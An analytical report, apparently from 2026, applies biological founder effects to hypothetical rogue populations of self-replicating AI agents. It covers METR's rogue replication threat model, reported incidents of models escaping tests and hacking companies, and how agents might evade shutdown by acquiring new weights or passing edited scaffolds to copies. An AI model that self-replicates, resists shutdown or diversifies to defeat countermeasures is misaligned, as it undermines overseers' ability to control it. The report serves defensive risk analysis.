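# Founder Effects and the Acquisition of New Weights in Rogue AI Populations

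## What a rogue AI population is and what its members inherit

A rogue AI population is a set of running AI agents that are outside anyone's authorised control and can start more agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and produces text) joined to software that lets it act, for example by browsing the web, running code or sending messages. Most writing on rogue populations concerns whether they could arise and how large they could grow, but this report concerns how alike their members would be. A population that grows from one model consists of near-identical copies. This resembles the founder effect in biology, where a new population started by very few individuals loses variation and its traits shift by chance.

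Suppose a thousand agents run copies of the same model on separate machines, and a defender who studies one of them finds a message that makes it stop working. The same message will probably stop most of the others, because they compute their responses from the same weights. If the agents ran forty unrelated models instead, the defender might need many different messages. The agents could become more varied by downloading other models from the internet, where a great many are free. How much that would help them depends on how fast they could do it, whether defenders would notice, and whether the new models would be useful to them.

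### What one agent passes to the next

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Even a small model has billions of them, stored in a file that any computer can copy exactly. 9 billion weights at two bytes each take up 18 gigabytes, roughly the size of a few high-definition films.

Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) explains that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion weights and have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down, whereas no company controls where people run small open-weight models. This makes an open-weight model the easier candidate for a founding model,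 the single model whose copies start a rogue population.

The weights run inside a scaffold, which is the instructions, memory, tools and program code that let a model act as an agent. The same weights can serve as a programming assistant in one scaffold and a travel agent in another. Some agents also use an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a particular base model. The adapter adjusts that model's own weights, so it is generally useless on a model with a different internal layout.

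*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, without human supervision, by copying the model weights, the application code and the runtime environment to other machines. The runtime environment is the supporting software that a model needs to run. So the new agent gets its parent's weights and scaffold, along with any adapter the parent was using.

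A new copy receives its parent's weights unchanged. Its runtime environment has to suit the new machine, so it may differ from the parent's for reasons unrelated to the parent. The scaffold may be partly changed, because much of it is text that the parent can edit before passing it on. Such edits can matter. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, success at a setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Copies can therefore inherit differences through notes while their weights stay the same.

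Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, point out that a self-copying agent could either carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub. If the weights are downloaded, the parent passes on an address rather than a file, and the new agent gets the same weights as long as the address is the same. But an agent that can download its founder's weights can also download different ones. Reproduction can then include external acquisition, which means taking on weights, adapters, code or tools that the founder did not carry. Getting the new weights to work well in the old scaffold is a separate and possibly harder task.

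### How researchers came to the idea

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave an influential early definition in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). A system is capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
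- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and make improvements to itself

The definition deliberately leaves out escape. METR wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights, and it noted that malicious people could then train the model further to bring out these abilities. A founding model therefore need not have escaped on its own, and whoever released it may have altered it first.

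OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own threat models, called "model autonomy" and "self-proliferation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares them with METR's and finds that their concepts differ but they share the same main elements: resource acquisition, self-replication and self-improvement.

In 2024 METR turned the list of abilities into a sequence of events, which it called the rogue replication threat model. The sequence starts when a developer releases a model or someone steals it. Agents running the model gain computing power and use it to run more agents, so the population grows. The agents evade attempts to shut them down and finally cause large-scale harm. The founder effect matters mostly at the evasion stage, because similarity makes the agents more vulnerable to these attempts. It matters less for growth,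 which depends on how many agents there are and how much they can earn, since a thousand identical agents may earn as much as a thousand varied ones.

METR later gave the scenario lower priority than other threats. The leading developers seem to have done the same, since *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards. There is a reasonable case for this ranking, because every stage has to succeed, and a model good enough to manage all of them could probably do serious damage sooner by a simpler route, with a person directing it. The required skill also looked distant in 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compared METR's finding that GPT-5 completed software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate to an estimated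 threshold of several weeks.

That last part of the case has weakened. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a METR estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. Sixteen months have passed since GPT-5 appeared, and four doublings from its figure come to about 36 hours, or most of a working week. This is a projection, not a measurement, and it is still less than weeks of work. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, nonetheless judged in October 2026 that small models may be only months from replicating across cheap household devices.

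*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes agents that people deliberately set loose from agents that start replicating on their own initiative, and notes that the second kind face additional barriers. The distinction matters less for the founder effect, because in both cases the population begins as copies of the original model.

### What had happened by December 2026

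News reports in 2026 used "rogue AI" and "escape" for several different things. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts them into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, as human hackers do. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment people have placed the agent in, such as a test. On 9 October, Sourbut judged that these two had already happened, and that full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical but perhaps close.

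An agent can break out of a test and reach systems all over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can still switch the model off. A rogue population requires full escape, with weights running on machines where no one in authority can switch the model off. It also needs a way to keep or replace those machines.

The summer's incidents fall on the near side of that gap. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in the headline of *AISN #78* that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped internal testing and hacked companies. The best-known case was the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, published the same month, described the incidents more precisely. All those reported by then had occurred during tests of hacking ability, and only the Hugging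 Face attack involved an AI breaking out. The others were what Sourbut calls breaking in.

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of anyone finding a self-sustaining rogue population. That is reassuring only to the extent that someone could have detected one. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the systems can do. A small population on scattered private machines might not make the news. It is still fair to assume that no rogue population exists yet, and to reason about one from its parts.

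### Why exact copies barely evolve

Writers on AI risk often assume that a rogue population would evolve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that copies that are better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference will outcompete and replace the less capable ones. This is natural selection, for which the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions. Members of the population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and the different kinds must reproduce at different rates.

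Copied agents can inherit their weights exactly, because a computer can copy the file without error and verify the copy. No organism can do this with its DNA. Agents can also easily reproduce at different rates. For example, an agent on a fast, unattended machine can leave many more copies than an agent on a machine that its owner wipes the next morning.

If all the copies have the same weights and the same scaffold, it is hard to see why some would be better at evading detection, as the survey's claim presupposes. The agents will behave differently from one another because they meet different situations and because language models usually pick their words partly at random. But selection can accumulate only heritable variation, meaning differences that members pass on to their copies, and members don't pass on differences that are due to luck.

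Suppose the defender's message stops each of the thousand agents with a probability of 95%, independently, and the agents are exact copies. About 50 survive. They survived by chance, so they and their copies are as vulnerable as the agents that were stopped. If the defender sends the message again before they multiply, two or three will be left, and a third round will probably stop those too.

Now suppose that 50 of the thousand agents carried an inherited difference, perhaps a line in their instructions, that makes the message harmless. The first round again leaves 50 agents, and the second leaves all 50. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in days. At three days per doubling, these 50 would be back to a thousand in about two weeks, all of them immune. The two populations looked the same after the first attack, but they differed in standing variation, the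 heritable variation that a population already has when its circumstances change.

The exact copies can still adapt to some extent. "Adaptation" in METR's phrase refers to an agent noticing that something has gone wrong, working out why, and changing what it does, rather than to selection. Bacteria cannot do this. An agent that succeeds can write the fix into its notes and pass it on, which creates new heritable variation, and good reasoning may produce such variation far faster than random mutation would. But all the agents reason with the same weights, so if one reliably fails to understand a problem, the other 999 probably will too. An agent also has no chance to reason its way around a message that stops it from running.

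### The argument

The case for taking external acquisition seriously can now be put as a short argument.

1. A rogue AI population that starts from one founding model has little heritable variation.
2. A population with little heritable variation adapts slowly to countermeasures, which are anything defenders do to raise the rate at which rogue agents are lost or lower the rate at which they are added. A single weakness may also be enough to remove most of it.
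3. The internet holds many weights, adapters, tools and pieces of code that the founding model did not carry, and a rogue population could take them.
4. **So** the shortage of variation lasts only until the population takes them, provided that it can do so quickly, without defenders noticing, and to some real benefit.

In the wider debate over whether AI systems can evolve, some biologists compare the third step to horizontal gene transfer, in which organisms pass genetic material to others that are not their offspring. Bacteria can gain drug resistance this way from an unrelated lineage, without a mutation of their own. If the comparison holds, the founder effect would give defenders a temporary advantage.

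The argument depends mostly on the conditions in the fourth step, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. A population that downloads many models quickly may be easier to notice, but one that moves slowly enough to stay hidden may receive the defender's message before it has downloaded them. A new model that is different enough to lack the founder's weaknesses may also lack the founder's skills, or whatever disposition made the founder replicate.

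## The founder effect in biology and what low variation costs

The idea that a uniform population adapts slowly, and may fail all at once, comes from biology. Biologists can calculate how much variation a few founders carry and how long new variation takes to appear in a population that has none. They have also watched uniform populations evolve in flasks, in simulations and in the wild. These results are less tidy than the calculations, and some populations that began with a single individual have done extremely well.

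### Mayr's founders

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr described the founder principle in 1942, in a passage that Tyler reproduces in *The Real Founder Effect*. Mayr noted that small populations often vary little, and that gradual, accidental gene loss does not always explain this. Sometimes a single pair, or a single fertilised female, started the whole population. Such founders carry only a very small part of their original population's variation.

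Mayr's example was the reef heron, which is either grey or white. Over most of its range, 10 to 30% of the birds are white. On the Marquesas Islands and in New Zealand, at the edges of the range, all of them are grey, while on the Tuamotu Islands half are white. Mayr thought the founders probably explained both patterns. Neither pattern requires one colour to be better than the other. If a fifth of the herons in a source population are white, five birds that reach a new island will all be grey about one time in three.

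Genetic drift is chance change in how common a gene variant is. It happens in every generation because some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, and it is stronger in small populations. A founder effect is strong drift at the start of a new population, and a bottleneck is similar drift in an existing population that shrinks. Variants lost in a bottleneck may be gone for good, whereas variants that founders leave behind still exist in the source population, and later arrivals can bring them. A rogue AI population is like a newly founded population in this respect, since the models it did not start from are still on the internet.

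Unlike all of these, selection is not a matter of luck, but it can be hard to tell apart from them in practice. Tyler objects that founders may not be a random sample, because the animals that cross a barrier may be unusually strong. Mayr attributed the dwarf and giant races found on islands to small founding populations, but Tyler thinks weak competition on islands is the likelier cause. In WashU's *Founder Events and Speciation* (2006), the biologist Alan Templeton defends Mayr by separating the founder event, which is somewhat random, from the changes that follow, which selection directs.

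Field studies have not settled how much each contributes. *Rapid morphological divergence following a human-mediated introduction* examines silvereyes, small birds that people brought to French Polynesia. Their bodies have changed in ways that fit selection on islands, but the researchers could not rule out drift as the only cause. *Lessons from a natural experiment* reports that cichlid fish in crater lakes changed shape most where the fewest fish founded the population. That would support Mayr, but the study covered only six lakes, and one accounts for most of the pattern.

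Tyler's objection applies quite well to AI. A founding model has to be able to copy itself, so it is not a random draw from all models, though its particular weaknesses may still be due to chance.

### How much variation a few founders carry

Most animals and plants are diploid, meaning they have two copies of each gene. Different versions of a gene are called alleles. Biologists measure variation mainly by counting alleles or by calculating heterozygosity, which is the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from the population are different alleles.

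If N diploid founders start a population, they carry 2N copies of each gene. Two copies drawn from the next generation trace back to the same founding copy with probability 1/(2N), which makes them identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two copies from the source population would. The founders therefore keep, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of the source population's heterozygosity.

Rare alleles are much more likely to be lost. If an allele makes up a fraction p of the copies in the source population, each founding copy is a different allele with probability 1 − p, and N diploid founders all lack the allele with probability (1 − p)^(2N).

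| Founders (N) | Heterozygosity kept | Chance of missing an allele at 5% | Chance of missing an allele at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | 75% | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 95% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.6% | 37% |

Ten founders keep nearly all of a population's heterozygosity but lose most of its rare alleles. *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* (Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman, 2024) gives an example from an immune gene in Magellanic penguins. Researchers found 45 alleles of this gene in 50 breeding pairs. Two penguins would keep 75% of the heterozygosity, but they have only four copies of the gene between them, so at least 41 of the 45 alleles would disappear. Ten penguins would keep 95% of the heterozygosity, but if the 45 alleles were equally common, they would carry only about 16 of them.

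Heterozygosity governs how fast a population can adapt now, and the number of alleles limits how far it can eventually adapt. Allendorf and colleagues imagine three captive bird populations about to return to the wild, where they will need more flight endurance. Population A has two alleles in equal numbers, worth 1 and 1.1 units of endurance. Population B has the same two plus a rare third allele worth 1.2. Population C has almost only the 1.0 allele, with the 1.2 allele at 1%. A and B improve fastest at first because their heterozygosity is high. In the long run B and C overtake A, provided they don't lose the rare allele by chance.

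*Allelic Richness following Population Founding Events* treats the best allele available as the long-run limit on adaptation. If the value of each allele is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of n alleles is worth n/(n + 1) on average. This average rises most with the first few additional alleles, from 0.5 with one allele to 0.67 with two, and reaches 0.95 with twenty.

The loss of variation also depends on how quickly the population grows after the founding. A population that stays at ten individuals loses 5% of its remaining heterozygosity each generation, so after ten generations it keeps only about 60%. One that grows quickly loses little more than it lost at the start. The formulas work reasonably well for real animals. *Heterozygosity in an Isolated Population of a Large Mammal* reports that a genetic model predicted the heterozygosity of a population founded by four individuals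 very well. In a simulation, a second group of arrivals carrying entirely new alleles hardly changed the heterozygosity but somewhat increased the number of alleles.

Bacteria are haploid, meaning that they have one copy of each gene. N haploid founders keep a fraction 1 − 1/N of the source population's genetic variation, which for a single cell is zero. The fraction is still zero if that cell first grows into a thousand identical cells and all of them move to a new flask, because the formula assumes founders drawn at random from a varied population, and a thousand copies of one cell count as a single draw. A rogue population that starts from copies of one model likewise starts with no variation in its weights.

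### New mutations and variants already present

A population without variation has to wait for mutations. Park, Simon and Krug (2009), in *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations*, estimate how long this takes in a population whose members reproduce without mating:

wait ≈ 1/(2NUs) generations

Here N is the population size, U is the chance that a newborn has a new beneficial mutation, and s is the advantage the mutation gives. If s = 0.05, carriers leave 5% more offspring than others.

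In a population of 10,000 with U at one in a million and s at 0.05, a beneficial mutation arises about once in 100 generations. Most vanish almost immediately because a lone carrier can easily leave no offspring. The chance of surviving this early stage is about 2s, or one in ten, so a mutation that lasts arises about once in 1,000 generations. The factor of 2 depends on how one models reproduction. *Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection* uses 1/(NUs) for this interval, which would give 2,000 generations.

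The successful mutation must then spread from one individual to all the others. This takes about 2 ln N/s generations, or nearly 370 here.

If 1% of the population already carries a variant, selection can act on it without waiting for it to arise. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by about 5% per generation, and it has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. That takes ln(9,801)/0.05, or about 184 generations. The variant is also fairly unlikely to be lost by chance. Park and colleagues estimate that chance stops being the main danger once there are about 1/(2s) carriers, which is ten in this example, and 1% of a population of 10,000 is a hundred carriers.

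At three days per generation, the doubling time assumed earlier for AI agents on household devices, 184 generations take a year and a half. Waiting for a new mutation to arise and spread would take more than eleven years. In both cases, selection on small advantages looks too slow to worry a defender much.

A large advantage, however, can spread a variant quickly. Suppose a poison spares the carriers of some variant but kills 95% of the other bacteria in each generation, as the message in the earlier example stops 95% of the agents. The ratio of carriers to others then rises twentyfold each generation, and the variant goes from 1% of the population to almost 99% in three generations. If a population of 10,000 has no carriers and the mutation rate is one in a million, the chance that a saving mutation appears before the poison kills them all is only about 1%.

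A varied population may still lack the variant it needs. *Soft Selective Sweeps in Evolutionary Rescue* points out that a variant that protects against a new threat may have been harmful before the threat arrived. Drug resistance can be like this. Selection would then have kept the variant rare or removed it, and even a diverse population would have to rely on new mutations.

The waiting time also depends heavily on U, which is hard to measure. Park and colleagues cite estimates for bacteria from one in ten million to one in ten thousand, with typical advantages between 1 and 5%. At the low end of both ranges, the wait for a population of 10,000 would be 50,000 generations. At the high end, the formula gives ten generations but no longer applies, because new beneficial mutations appear before earlier ones have finished spreading.

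Without mating, two useful mutations in different individuals cannot come together in one descendant, so their lineages compete. One lineage has to lose, unless the second mutation arises again among the descendants of the first. Biologists call this clonal interference. Because of it, the speed of adaptation in large asexual populations rises only with the logarithm of their size, so going from a million members to a trillion roughly doubles the speed.

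Mating removes this obstacle. *Variable jackpot individuals provide most alleles for repeated, rapid adaptation to freshwater* describes three lake populations of sticklebacks whose founders came from the sea. A small minority of the founders carried most of the alleles that were useful in fresh water, and these alleles spread quickly because their carriers bred with the other fish. In a clonal population, a lineage with useful alleles can spread them only by replacing the other lineages.

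In very large populations, the distinction between new and standing variation starts to disappear. *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation* argues that so many fruit flies are alive at any time that almost every possible single-site change to their DNA already exists in one of them. So low variation is mainly a problem for populations that are small relative to their mutation rate. A clonal population can escape the problem by growing, if it has enough time and makes enough copying errors.

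### When the environment keeps moving

All these calculations assume that the environment changes once and then stays the same. In *Failure of the fittest*, Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026) model an environment that never stops changing. Each individual has a trait, such as a preferred temperature, and is more likely to die the further the trait is from the current best value, which moves at a constant speed. Offspring inherit the trait with small random changes.

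Earlier mathematical work assumed an infinitely large population, in which some individuals always have the best trait, however rare it is, and later generations of an asexual population descend from them. A real population may have no such individuals. In simulations by Hall and colleagues, finite asexual populations matched the older predictions at low speeds but collapsed at higher speeds that they were predicted to survive. Sexual populations matched the predictions throughout, because they depend on the average trait rather than on a few exceptional lineages.

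The size a population needs to keep its best-adapted members grows extremely fast with the speed of change. To a first approximation,

ln K = c²/(2σ³)

where K is the number of individuals the environment can support, c is the speed and σ is the typical size of a mutation. With σ at 0.05, a speed of 0.04 requires a K of about 600. At a speed of 0.06 the same formula gives about 1.8 million. These are rough figures, since the formula leaves out smaller terms, but they show why sheer numbers are a poor substitute for variation when conditions change quickly. Larger mutations help much more.

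This is probably the most relevant model for a rogue population whose opponents keep changing their countermeasures. But the comparison is imperfect in an important way, because agents that can rewrite their own instructions or download something new are not limited to small random steps.

### Digital prey

Few experiments have varied the amount of standing variation directly, because it is hard to know exactly which genotypes a living population contains. O'Donnell, Parigi and colleagues (2014), in *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History*, avoided this problem by using Avida, a program in which short pieces of self-copying code live on a grid, consume resources and mutate. These digital organisms evolve by selection. The researchers wanted to know whether a population's variation or its evolutionary history mattered more when a new predator arrived.

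Sixty populations first evolved for about 20,000 generations, each starting from nine identical organisms. Mutations could produce an instruction for attacking other organisms in only half of the populations, so predators evolved in that half.

The researchers then picked one prey population with a history of predators and one without. From each they made three kinds of starting population:

- high variation, an exact duplicate of the original population
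- intermediate variation, a sample with about half the diversity
- a clone, with every member a copy of one randomly chosen organism

The experiment used 30 populations of each kind for each history, or 180 in total. All lived with an unfamiliar set of predators for about 500 generations. The researchers then made the populations compete in pairs, with and without another set of predators, and recorded how the prey behaved and how often predators attacked them.

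A history of predators mattered far more than variation. Populations with that history did better on average in every pairing against populations without it, even when the predators were absent. Variation helped only the populations without that history, since clones that had it did about as well as varied populations that had it. Clones without it were the only group that suffered more attacks after 500 generations of evolution than before.

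O'Donnell and colleagues suggest that long exposure to predators had left most genotypes close to a good defence, so almost any of them could found a successful clone. Without that exposure, they suggest, useful genetic material was rare, so a randomly chosen founder usually lacked it. This seems plausible, but all 90 populations with a given history descended from one original population. The experiment would show the same result if the one chosen to represent a history of predators happened to be exceptionally good. The comparison between clones and varied populations is firmer, because the researchers drew the clones' founders afresh.

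A founding model's training is the closest thing it has to a history. The experiment suggests that a uniform population may cope well with threats that resemble those in its founder's training, and that its uniformity will harm it most when a threat is unlike anything in that training.

Avida can also overstate what a single founder can achieve. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) ran it 30 times from one organism with the standard settings. On average, 8.6 of the nine rewarded logical operations evolved and became common within 10,000 generations, and fitness rose about 20-million-fold. But the standard settings reward these operations very generously. The simplest doubles an organism's rate of reproduction, and the hardest multiplies it by 32. When Nelson and Sanford cut the benefit to 7.5% or less, no operations evolved through selection.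 That threshold is specific to Avida, with its small populations and very high mutation rate, and bacteria routinely adapt through smaller advantages.

### Lenski's bacteria

The best-known case comes from the biologist Richard Lenski, who started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain in 1988. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how the laboratory transfers 1% of each population to fresh food every day and freezes a sample every 500 generations. The bacteria have to double between six and seven times a day to recover from the hundredfold dilution.

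These populations were still improving after 50,000 generations, which suggests that starting without variation was not a permanent handicap. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the measurements. Progress slows over time on both curves, but only one has a ceiling, and the one without a ceiling fitted much better. The experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the pandemic forced the laboratory to freeze the populations, according to *The stagnation paradox*.

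The bacteria also adapted quite fast at first. Lenski's data imply a fitness gain of about 13% over the first 500 generations, or roughly eleven weeks. *Reducing the ionizing radiation background does not significantly affect the evolution* reports similar gains in a separate team's *E. coli*, 12% under normal background radiation and 9% under reduced radiation.

Fitness here means success in direct competition with the ancestor, not a larger population. *The stagnation paradox* stresses that the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. Similarly, a strain of AI agents that beats its rivals to the available machines would not necessarily make the whole population larger.

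So a uniform start did not prevent long and steady adaptation, but the conditions were very favorable. Each flask holds hundreds of millions of bacteria, so even rare mutations occur all the time. The food and temperature stay the same from year to year, and nothing attacks the bacteria. The experiment shows that a large clone can create its own variation when it has time, but it provides little evidence about a small clone under attack.

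### Clonal invaders

Invasive species are a harsher test because they have to survive outside the laboratory. The extreme case is the marbled crayfish, whose members all appear to descend from a single animal. They are all female and reproduce without mating, so one crayfish can start a population in a pond. The species was first noticed in the German aquarium trade in the 1990s, and has since established itself in the wild in several European countries and spread across much of Madagascar.

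*Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* notes that single genotypes and clonal plants have caused many invasions, and concludes that genetic diversity may not be crucial for establishment and spread. It adds that varied populations are more likely than clonal ones to survive attack by pests and pathogens.

An invasive population started by a few founders should have little genetic variation, and low variation usually goes with a high risk of extinction, yet some of these populations spread across whole regions. This "genetic paradox" of invasive species has long puzzled biologists. *Species Differentiation on a Dynamic Landscape* discusses some possible answers. A population that grows quickly after its founding loses little further variation. Some variation that had no visible effect in the old population may also become available to selection in the new one, because a gene's effect can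 depend on which other genes are present.

Some apparent cases of the paradox turn out not to be real. According to historical records, as few as four animals may have founded one of Germany's raccoon populations, but *Historical Invasion Records Can Be Misleading* reports genetic evidence that others joined later, probably including escaped pets. *Invasion genomics of lionfish in the Mediterranean Sea* finds as much diversity in the Mediterranean as in the Red Sea, which points to a large number of arrivals. In the western Atlantic, however, lionfish have invaded with reduced diversity.

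These examples are also biased toward invasions that succeeded, because most failed introductions leave no record. The marbled crayfish therefore shows that a single founder can be enough, but not how often. The same bias would affect the first rogue AI population anyone discovers, because it would have lasted long enough to be found.

### Growth, adaptation and shared vulnerability

Low variation can reduce a population's growth, slow its later adaptation and expose every member to the same threat, and a population can suffer any one of these effects without the others. The paradox arises partly from treating them as a single handicap.

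Low variation slows a population's growth mostly through sexual reproduction. When relatives mate, their offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful allele. In many flowering plants, low variation also leaves fewer compatible mates, because pollen cannot fertilise a plant that carries the same allele of a particular gene. Allendorf and colleagues give the example of the button wrinklewort, an Australian daisy whose populations of fewer than 100 plants have few alleles of this gene and set much less seed than populations of more than 1,000. Clones avoid both problems because they reproduce without mating, and the clones of a healthy founder are healthy too. Copied models are like clones in this respect.

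Slower adaptation harms a population only when conditions change. An invasive species in a mild climate with few enemies may not suffer from it for decades.

Shared vulnerability can be fatal within a single generation and does not depend on evolution. Allendorf and colleagues point to tropical trees, whose small, isolated populations have fewer variants of the genes that detect pathogens. These populations have weaker immune responses and are more susceptible to the diseases of their own species.

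Genetic variety can make a population less likely to be wiped out by disease without reducing its average losses. Suppose that each new disease has a one in ten chance of being able to wipe out any given genotype, independently of the others. A clone has only one genotype, so each disease has a one in ten chance of destroying the whole population. A population with ten genotypes in equal numbers also loses a tenth of its members to each disease on average, but one disease will almost never kill everyone, and the survivors can multiply.

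The varied population's advantage shrinks as the diseases keep coming. After twenty diseases, the clone has a 12% chance of surviving. The varied population has a 73% chance of having at least one genotype left, but on average only one or two of the original ten remain. Repeated diseases deplete standing variation, and without a source of new variants the varied population ends up almost as uniform as the clone.

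Assuming independence also overstates how safe the varied population is, because related genotypes tend to have the same weaknesses. Ten lightly modified copies of one organism might give only as much protection as two or three unrelated organisms. And a human defender looks for an attack that works on the most common type, rather than sending diseases at random, so the odds of success are far better than one in ten.

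## What can vary among copies of one model

Agents running copies of one model can come to differ in their instructions, notes, tools and any adapters they have. Copying errors, which create variation among bacteria descended from a single cell, cause almost no variation among models because computers copy files almost perfectly. How uniform a rogue population stays depends on how many of these differences its members pass on.

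### Copying errors

The 18-gigabyte model from the earlier example consists of 144 billion bits. If a computer miscopied one bit in every million billion, about one copy in 7,000 would contain an error, which would usually change a single weight and make no visible difference. If one error in a million were useful, the population would have to make about 7 billion copies to get one useful change. A parent can rule out even these errors by comparing checksums, short numbers computed from the whole file, and copying again if they differ.

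A parent may also change the weights on purpose. If the new machine has too little memory, the parent can round the weights to fewer digits, which makes the file smaller and the model slightly different. Later copies inherit the rounding. But any parent that rounds the same file in the same way gets the same result, so rounding produces only a few standard versions.

### What passes to the next copy

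In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to check whether an AI system can pass on changes to its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies. The same test works for each way copies of one model can differ.

| What differs | Does the next copy inherit it? |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen words | No, unless the agent saves them in its notes |
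| Responses to different circumstances | No |
| Instructions | Yes, if the parent passes on its edited version |
| Memory and notes | Yes, if the parent copies them |
| Tools and program code | Yes, if they run on the new machine |
| Adapter | Yes, if the new agent runs the same base model |
| Weights after further training | Yes, unless the new agent downloads the original weights |

Copies' responses to their circumstances can look like variation between the copies themselves. An agent on a slow laptop may write short programs, while its copy on a fast server runs long searches. If the two swapped machines, they would probably swap habits too, which would show that the difference came from the machines. Botanists use a similar test when they grow plants from different regions in one garden to see which differences remain. Selection cannot accumulate differences of this kind, although the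 flexibility behind them helps every copy cope.

Random word choices usually disappear when a task ends, but they can last if other agents read them. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) showed this with copies of GPT-4o that met in pairs. In each meeting, one copy proposed a name for an object and the other noted it. No name was correct, and the copies received no reward. Groups of 24 agents with three possible names came to agree on one, but the name varied between trials. Agreement grew from early random choices, which became evidence for the next agents.

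This process resembles genetic drift and depends on population size in a similar way. With two possible names, "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from trial to trial among 8 agents, while "Cat" won consistently among 800. In Tanaka's model, chance alone would take a hundred times as many rounds of meetings to produce a winner among 800 agents as among 8, which leaves time for a slight preference to prevail. Small, isolated groups of copies could therefore drift into different habits by chance, while in large groups the tendencies that all the copies share are more likely to determine which habits prevail.

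Communication also removes differences within a group. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents working together can develop converging preferences and correlated errors.

Notes and edited instructions are a more promising source of variation. Passing them on is Lamarckian inheritance, which *Instrumental succession* defines as the transmission of characteristics that an organism acquired during its lifetime. An agent can also acquire new notes and instructions without reproducing. In Continual Harness, a system cited by Rana and Singh, an agent refines its prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run and can combine this with updates to the model.

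### Evolving a scaffold around fixed weights

The best-known evidence that scaffolds can evolve is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built to improve programming agents. It starts with one agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats the following steps 80 times:

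1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few children.
2. The parent studies records of its own attempts at test tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents on one of the two benchmarks go on to 200.
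4. The program adds the agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Scores rose from 20.0 to 50.0% on one benchmark, SWE-bench, which tests how well agents fix problems in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7% on the other, Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Agents on the winning line of descent twice scored below their parents, so a program that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

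Bacteria need far more than eighty variants to improve because their mutations are random, whereas these agents looked for the cause of a failure before changing anything. The improvements also carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. A population that later changed its weights might therefore keep much of the improvement from its scaffold.

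It is less clear that this counts as natural selection. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards uncontrolled evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is breeding, because people chose the benchmarks and benchmark scores largely decide which agents reproduce. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding can still go wrong, because tests of a complex system's behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also say that the self-replication seen in AI systems so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

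Boudry seems right about the selection criterion. Still, the experiment shows that agents with identical weights can differ, in ways they pass on, by enough to more than double a benchmark score. In a rogue population, survival would replace the benchmark and would be a much less informative test.

Several systems from 2026 extend the result. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. Their median score at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 71% on new papers, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewer. The starting score was 0 only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The median stayed at 0 when each new agent replaced its predecessor, with no archive. People still set the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

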